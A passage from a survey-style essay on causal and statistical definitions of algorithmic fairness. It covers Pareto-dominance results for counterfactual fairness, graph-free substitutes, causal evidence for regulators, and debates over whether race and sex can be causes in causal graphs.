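The lottery result also has an exception, which Nilforoshan and colleagues note. If race changes every score by the same amount, the college can satisfy the definition with thresholds that differ by that amount. In the table, this means admitting the top half of each group, which no other rule dominates. Whether counterfactual fairness permits a sensible policy or only a lottery therefore depends on how people's actual and counterfactual scores are related, the same unknown as in Silva's counterexample. With normal distributions, a correlation of 0.99 leaves only the lottery, even though admitting the top half of each group would give just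 4.5% of people a different decision if their race were different. A definition that allowed a few such differences would be much less restrictive.

### Why the result covers almost every population

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a general theorem about *counterfactual equalized odds*. This criterion requires that, among applicants who would graduate if admitted, a college admit the same share of each group, and that it do the same among applicants who would not graduate. For almost every population, every policy that satisfies this criterion is strongly dominated. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, similar to how almost every dart misses the exact centre of the board.

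The proof is a counting argument. An undominated policy ranks applicants within each group by their chance of graduating and sets one threshold per group. With two groups, the college can choose two thresholds, but it needs one to fill exactly the available places and the other to equalise the groups' admission rates among future graduates. The groups' admission rates among everyone else will then be equal only by coincidence.

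In the example, admitting the top half of each group accepts 58% of the white applicants who would graduate and 61% of the Black ones. The college can bring both to about 59% by giving seven places to white applicants with 60 instead of Black applicants with 50. It would then admit 38% of the white applicants who would not graduate and 39% of the Black ones. The theorem sets no minimum on the loss from closing this tiny remaining gap, so a dominated policy could be almost as good as the best one.

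The theorem is also not a reason to prefer statistical definitions in general. Nilforoshan and colleagues extend it to ordinary equalized odds. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reports that in its own admissions example, no undominated policy satisfied predictive parity, a statistical criterion related to calibration. Demographic parity adds only one condition, so an undominated policy can satisfy it, such as admitting the top half of each group.

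### Replies to the Pareto argument

Silva doesn't mention Nilforoshan and colleagues, but rejects this kind of complaint. Counterfactual fairness limits the information that goes into a prediction. It does not determine how a college should fill its places, and nobody should expect it to produce Pareto-efficient policies by itself. A college could predict grades with a counterfactually fair model and then set a minimum intake from each background. This works if the college may use an estimate of the hidden trait, as in Kusner's Level 2. On the stricter reading, the prediction would often have to be the same for everyone, so the college couldn't use it to rank applicants.

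The argument also assumes that only totals matter. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes people who see fairness constraints as ends in themselves from those who see them as a means to good outcomes, and finds both views defensible in principle. Someone who holds that race should never affect a person's chances can accept that this means fewer graduates, but might still object to a lottery that ignores preparation completely.

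Another reply is that the argument takes the chance of graduating as given, though prejudice or poverty may continue to hold students back after admission. Silva argues that institutions should share the risk instead of turning people away because of it. A university could make it easier to transfer to another programme, and a government could guarantee loans to businesses whose owners face prejudice. These measures could change which policies are best, but the admissions example leaves out their cost.

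Nilforoshan and colleagues would still use causal reasoning. They would choose policies by their expected consequences, which requires knowing who would graduate if admitted. A college can investigate this causal question by admitting some borderline applicants at random, but it can't assign race at random.

Other researchers have developed this approach. Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, propose requiring a new policy to benefit each group equally. This prevents the policy from adding to a gap but leaves any existing gap in place. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) gives examples in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems unfair, and others in which equalized odds has unintended effects. The paper therefore looks for unfairness in the decision-maker's goals.

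### Substitutes that need no graph

Some recent methods promise part of the benefit of causal definitions without a graph. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, average a trained model's predictions for S = 0 and S = 1, as Anthis and Veitch's method does, but with equal weights:

R = ½ [f(X, 0) + f(X, 1)].

They call a model counterfactually fair if f(X, 0) = f(X, 1). This differs from Kusner's definition because it changes S while keeping every feature the same. Any model that leaves out S satisfies their definition.

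Averaging over S can go wrong, as the red-car example shows. The insurer's fair model was R = 100X − 200S, and averaging over S gives R = 100X − 100. Members of the group S = 1, whose cars are 2 points redder on average, then pay an average of $200 more than the other group. Leaving race out of the training data produced a gap of only $100.

On Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data, averaging reduced the demographic parity gap by up to 38%, so most of the gap remained in every test. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. The method can remove a model's direct use of S, but that is not what most people mean by counterfactual fairness.

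Ferrara proposes two statistical tests for models whose workings are secret. One checks whether a ranking still depends on the sensitive attribute S among people with the same relevant features. If the auditor has all the model's inputs, any such dependence shows that the model uses S directly; otherwise, it could come from the missing inputs.

In Ferrara's other test, an "inspector" model predicts a person's group from how much each feature contributed to the original model's prediction for that person. Success counts as evidence of unequal treatment. The test can catch opposite biases that cancel out in the final predictions. But suppose the hypothetical firm's model uses only experience, which two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women have. With equal numbers of men and women, the inspector can be right two-thirds of the time by predicting "man" for everyone whose experience raised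 their score and "woman" for everyone else. The test would flag the model even if everyone accepted experience as a reason to hire.

### Causal evidence for regulators

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) want regulated firms to publish a causal graph before they use a model. The firm marks each path as allowed or forbidden and attaches a tamper-evident record of the graph to every decision, so it can't later claim that a disputed gap was due to education or family status. The paper proposes measuring the *causal harm rate*, the share of people whose decision would change if S changed along the forbidden paths only.

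One test used 10,000 synthetic credit applicants. In one version, gender affected approval only through debt and credit scores, which were allowed paths in the graph. The harm rate was zero even though the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women. In another version, a direct penalty for women raised the harm rate to 43%. Measuring demographic parity detected both gaps but could not show which one was acceptable.

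The weakness is that the firm supplies the graph. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left out the direct arrow, the measured harm in the same discriminatory data fell from 43% to 1.2%. Adding an unnecessary arrow raised it only to 44.5%. A regulator could therefore require every graph to include the direct arrow unless the firm can justify leaving it out. It could also require results for several plausible graphs, as in the audits by Valério and colleagues.

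Other parts of the evidence are weaker. A test of proxy discrimination penalised applicants over 55 and produced a harm rate of 39%. But gender has no influence on age in the published equations, so this penalty can't be an effect of gender. On the German credit data, the harm rate was 20.4% and the demographic parity gap was 8.7 points, which Kareem and Çeliktaş take as proof that parity understates harm. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the harm rate counts changed decisions in both directions, while gains and losses can cancel in the parity gap.

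American regulators want a different kind of causal evidence. Under the Justice Department's June 2026 position, a plaintiff in a disparate-impact case must show that a specific hiring practice caused the gap between groups. An employer can test this directly, for example by dropping an aptitude test for a random half of its applicants and comparing the gap in each half. This experiment measures the effect of the practice, so neither side has to assume what an applicant would have been like with a different race or sex.

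## Whether race and sex can be causes in a graph

Every graph with an arrow out of the sensitive attribute S assumes that S could have been different while everything it doesn't influence stayed the same. To measure the effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, for example, an analyst compares the decision a woman received with the decision she would have received as a man. Some critics say this comparison makes no sense because nobody can change a person's sex in an experiment. More recent critics argue that sex isn't separate from the things the graph presents as its effects.

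### No causation without manipulation

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that only something that could be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. His maxim was "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that this rule excludes race and gender because nobody can meaningfully assign them to a person.

The objection is that it is unclear what changing someone's race in an experiment would involve, even setting aside whether it would be practical. By contrast, no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but it is clear what that experiment would involve. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) argues that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. A drug trial can show that a drug causes an outcome, rather than merely being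 evidence of it, because the people who get the drug and the people who get the placebo are otherwise alike on average. If changing someone's race meant changing everything else about her, we couldn't tell whether race caused an outcome or only indicated other properties that did.

There may also be too many possible interventions. We could imagine changing how a person looks, how others see her, or whether she lives in a society with racial inequality, and each change could have a different effect. Some interventions also wouldn't test whether a particular decision was discriminatory. Weinberger discusses a fictional experiment that alters a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. Even if this were possible, it wouldn't show whether an employer discriminated against a candidate last week, because after a different life she might never have applied for the job.

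### Changing what the decision-maker sees

A popular reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin in 2011, is that the cause is how the decision-maker perceives the applicant. Researchers can change perceived race by changing the name on a résumé. According to *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the effect of perceived race is well defined, while the effect of race itself is less so.

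Perceived race can replace S as the cause on the direct arrow, but not in the whole graph. Suppose race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. As Weinberger points out, the hiring employer's perception of an applicant's race can't have affected the qualifications she already has.

Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. An arrow out of S is then shorthand for several narrower claims, such as claims about names or neighbourhoods. Weinberger objects that this doesn't explain how researchers choose the names. In the best-known résumé experiment, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan rejected the names Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey did not see them as Black names, even though both were disproportionately common among Black Americans. The names had to signal race, which is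 different from being elements of it.

Pearl accepts causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon, which causes tides. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* reports that Pearl admits the choice of manipulation may matter, but considers the effect of do(S = s) well defined even when no manipulation is specified. This is true within a set of equations. But while we can use physics to work out what the tides would be if the moon were further away, we have no comparable theory for working out what a particular woman's life would have been like as a man.

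Weinberger proposes keeping race as the cause but manipulating only its signals. The same approach works for art. Buyers pay far more for an original painting than for a near-identical forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can measure the effect of authenticity by changing only the label, listing an original as a forgery and seeing how much less buyers offer.

This also covers studies in which researchers don't alter a signal. In 2006, Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night. If police can't see drivers' race in the dark, a larger racial disparity during the day is evidence that race influences whom they stop.

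### Which arrows need a change of sex

The objection that sex can't be a cause because it can't be manipulated applies only weakly to the direct arrow from sex to the decision. In the Berkeley admissions example, we only have to imagine women writing "male" on the application form, not what they would have been like as men.

The effect of the arrow from sex to department depends on which department a woman would have chosen if she had been a man, and changing the sex on a form can't show that. Counterfactual fairness has the same problem with every feature that S influences, such as the law students' test scores.

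This objection applies less to the model with a hidden fair decision, D_f. In the graph D_f → D ← S, the arrow from S describes how recruiters distorted the record, so we only need to imagine changing what the recruiters saw. The assumption that D_f is independent of S means that equal shares of men and women deserve a yes, and it involves no change to anyone's sex.

### Causal and constitutive relations

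In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the model of discrimination as a "treatment effect of race" is wrong. In her view, race is a social category made up of practices, institutions and expectations, so it can't be isolated as a single treatment.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this criticism to causal graphs. A cause and its effect exist independently, and the cause comes first, as when someone throws a rock and then a window breaks. A *constitutive* relation explains what makes something the kind of thing it is. For example, August is part of summer in the Northern Hemisphere by definition, not because it causes summer.

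Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is Catholicism. Suppose an analyst wants to know how being Catholic affects some outcome, and the data also record belief in the resurrection of Christ, belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. The analyst could draw a causal graph with these beliefs and practices as causes of being Catholic or as effects of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think both graphs are wrong, because the beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is. Holding them fixed would not isolate the effect of being Catholic, since it is unclear what "Catholic" would mean without them.

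They reject *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one mechanism in a graph without changing the others. They imagine replacing Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple. If modularity held, every Catholic could make this change and Catholicism would keep its meaning and all its other effects. They accept that an individual can skip Mass and still be Catholic, but they claim that changing the practice for everyone could change the category.

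Pearl answered earlier attacks on modularity by saying that we can define an intervention even if we have no tool to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the intervention may leave us with a different object. For example, if we remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, we get a hydroxide ion, which may behave quite differently.

### Mathematics at Berkeley

In the Berkeley graph, an arrow from sex to department represents, among other things, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this pattern is part of what sex means in our society, where "math is a male-y thing".

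Suppose a mathematics department admits women at a rate 10 percentage points below the rate for equally qualified men because its staff see mathematics as a male subject. If the two arrows are separate mechanisms, the penalty would still be 10 points in a world where equal numbers of men and women applied. But staff in that world might not see mathematics as a male subject, and the penalty might disappear.

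This is a good objection to some uses of the graph, but not to all. Changing the sex on one application would leave the overall pattern of applications almost unchanged, so the 10-point penalty is still a meaningful description of how the department treats a woman today. The objection applies more strongly to Zhang and Bareinboim's forecasts of the gap that would remain after a reform, because a large enough reform could change how people see the groups. A defender of the graph could add arrows from one year's applications to the next year's attitudes, but then the effect of sex in one year would no longer describe its effect in the next.

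Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that a direct effect is morally important only because of the social patterns around it. They imagine someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and may be wrong, but not in the way that concerns discrimination law. It would be wrong in that way if society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and steered them into other subjects. Lily Hu makes a similar point in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019). She says researchers send out résumés from Greg and Jamal, not Katie and Claire, because only the first pair of names is tied to the history that makes unequal treatment a concern.

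Users of causal graphs can accept this. Traag and Waltman already say that ethics, not data, determines whether an effect is justified. But the constitutive view also changes which effects count as direct. Suppose an employer never asks about religion but rejects everyone who attends Mass. In a causal graph, religion affects hiring only indirectly, through attendance. If attending Mass is part of being Catholic, the employer is acting on religion itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the usual grounds for separating direct from indirect effects, or intentional discrimination from disparate impact, are unsound. They add that acting on such a feature isn't always wrong, and that deciding when it is wrong requires a moral theory.

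### A diagram of what makes up a group

They propose *constitutive diagrams* as an alternative to causal graphs. A diagram for "Catholic" would show the beliefs, practices and institutions that together make the category what it is, with no claim that one came before another. A diagram for sex could include who applies to which departments and the association of mathematics with men.

The diagram leads to a different counterfactual question, which is how the meaning of a group would change if one of its constituents changed. For example, if the pope declared that popes are no longer infallible, this would change what it means to be Catholic, and therefore how being Catholic affects other things. In the Berkeley case, someone could ask what would have to change for mathematics to stop being a male subject, instead of asking how much of the gap runs through each path.

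So far this is only a sketch of a method, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open how to decide whether a feature is constitutive and offer no calculation for classifying a model's output as fair or unfair. In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) tries to determine when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. Hu argues that a theory of race as socially constructed can settle this, while approaches that separate the causal effects of race cannot. An auditor applying such a theory to zip codes would still have to persuade a lender that living in a certain area is part of being Black.

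### Finding Jamal's white counterpart

Path-specific methods seem to answer some of this criticism, because they recognise that race affects a person's life long before any decision. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu tests them on Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. To find out whether an employer treated him fairly, we have to compare him with the white student he would have been. Hu offers three candidates:

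| White counterpart | School | Grade average |
|---|---|---|
| Same record as Jamal | Same school | 3.7 |
| Adjusted for the racial gap at Jamal's school | Same school | 3.9 |
| Adjusted for the national racial gap | Mostly white school nearby | 3.82 |

All the gaps are facts, so we can't choose among them on factual grounds. Hu concludes that we first judge an outcome unfair and then draw the graph to match. A method's results agree with our moral judgement only because we chose the unfair paths to fit it, and we choose different paths when they disagree.

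A causal modeller would reply that the graph and its equations determine the counterpart. If race influences which school Jamal attends, the counterpart may attend the other one. The model makes the choice of counterpart explicit, though it doesn't justify it. But Hu goes too far in suggesting that causal reasoning adds little to moral judgement. Berkeley's overall admissions gap looked like discrimination against women until Bickel and colleagues examined the departments separately, and their findings gave people a reason to change their minds.

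### Replies from defenders of causal models

Silva dismisses one version of the objection as an "old favorite zombie". It holds that no aspect of race can meaningfully be a cause, because race has many aspects and no obvious intervention controls them all. Silva is right that this conclusion doesn't follow, since a name can affect callbacks even if race as a whole is too complicated to manipulate. Silva also quotes Cosma Shalizi's remark that many of the statisticians who deny that race is a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects SAT scores. This is a point about motives, and neither reply addresses Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that the supposed effects of race are part of race.

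Weinberger replies more directly to Kohler-Hausmann, who had described a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would misunderstand the society, because people are deferring to a status. Weinberger agrees, but points out that giving a cape and stick to a Non-Royal is still a good test of whether people treat the two groups differently. The test doesn't require anyone to believe that Royals are biologically distinct.

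Weinberger adds that the law needs such tests. An employer can legally reject a candidate out of personal dislike. If we could never distinguish changing a person's race from changing everything about her, we couldn't distinguish racial discrimination from personal dislike either.

Weinberger illustrates the method's limits with the 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Academics commissioned a play in which a man repeated Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's, so this doesn't show that Clinton faced no discrimination. A fairer test might have the man smile less, but then almost every gesture might need changing. Weinberger concedes that when the list of signals is open-ended, the question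 has no clear causal interpretation.

### What people perceive when they perceive race

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that even a simple signal can change more than one perception. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where onlookers watch a woman move a stick and mutter. If she has warts and a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell. If she has neither, they see a woman waving a branch and talking to herself. An experimenter who varied the warts and hat would be wrong to claim that only her perceived status had changed, because her perceived behaviour would change too.

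Psychologists have found similar effects with race. In one study that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. Other studies found that Black-sounding names trigger beliefs about income and criminal records. If these beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, controlling for them removes part of the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't oppose experiments on discrimination, but they want researchers to state what they think a perception of race includes and what they would consider fair treatment.

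In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that both sides wrongly assume an effect of race must hold everything else equal. People generally assign race by actual or presumed descent, so a white person with a background more typical of Black people is unusual but still white. A researcher can therefore combine either race with any background, or let backgrounds differ as they do in society.

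Take prosecutors who read arrest files, an example Leavitt shares with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. In a version with invented numbers, prosecutors charge 60% of people arrested in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood and 40% of those arrested in a rich, mostly white one, whatever their race. An experiment that pairs race and neighbourhood at random would find an all-else-equal effect of zero. But suppose 80% of Black arrests and 20% of white arrests happen in the poor neighbourhood. Weighting the same results by these shares gives

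Black: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

White: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

Leavitt calls this 12-point difference the *within-race* effect. The choice between the two effects can change a study's result. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on political candidates, Hispanic voters showed a clear preference for a Hispanic candidate under the within-race effect but not under the all-else-equal effect.

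Both are effects on a decision-maker, so neither requires changing the race of the person in the file. However, the prosecutors in the example ignore race completely, and whether the 12 points amount to discrimination depends on whether they may consider the neighbourhood, which is the old disagreement about which paths are fair. Leavitt's effects also don't measure whether race influenced where someone lived, so they can't be used to work out the counterfactual features that path-specific methods and counterfactual fairness need.

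### Hidden variables and the constitutive objection

The constitutive objection is most serious for models with a hidden personal trait. The graph S → X ← U assumes that each person has a trait U, such as knowledge, that would stay the same if their race were different. But if unequal schooling is part of what it means to be Black in a society, there may be no fact about what a Black student's grades would have been with the same knowledge and a different race. The three steps of counterfactual fairness still produce a number, but it depends entirely on the model's equations.

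Silva shows that a modeller can avoid interpreting the trait as "knowledge" by making the prediction a weighted sum of the scores a person would have under each value of S. This removes one questionable concept but still requires the score Jamal would have had as a white student. A law school could avoid claiming that the adjustment reveals anyone's counterfactual score, but it would then need a moral argument that the adjustment is a fair way to compare students from different groups.

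Models with a hidden fair decision, D_f, don't need such counterfactual scores, but someone still has to define a fair decision. At a college, for example, they must decide whether choice of department is a neutral preference or part of the disadvantage of being a woman.

Statistical criteria have the same problem. Demographic parity doesn't require an arrow out of S, but an auditor still has to decide who belongs to each group and why equality between those groups matters. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize fairness research in general on this point, saying it has paid very little attention to what a group is.
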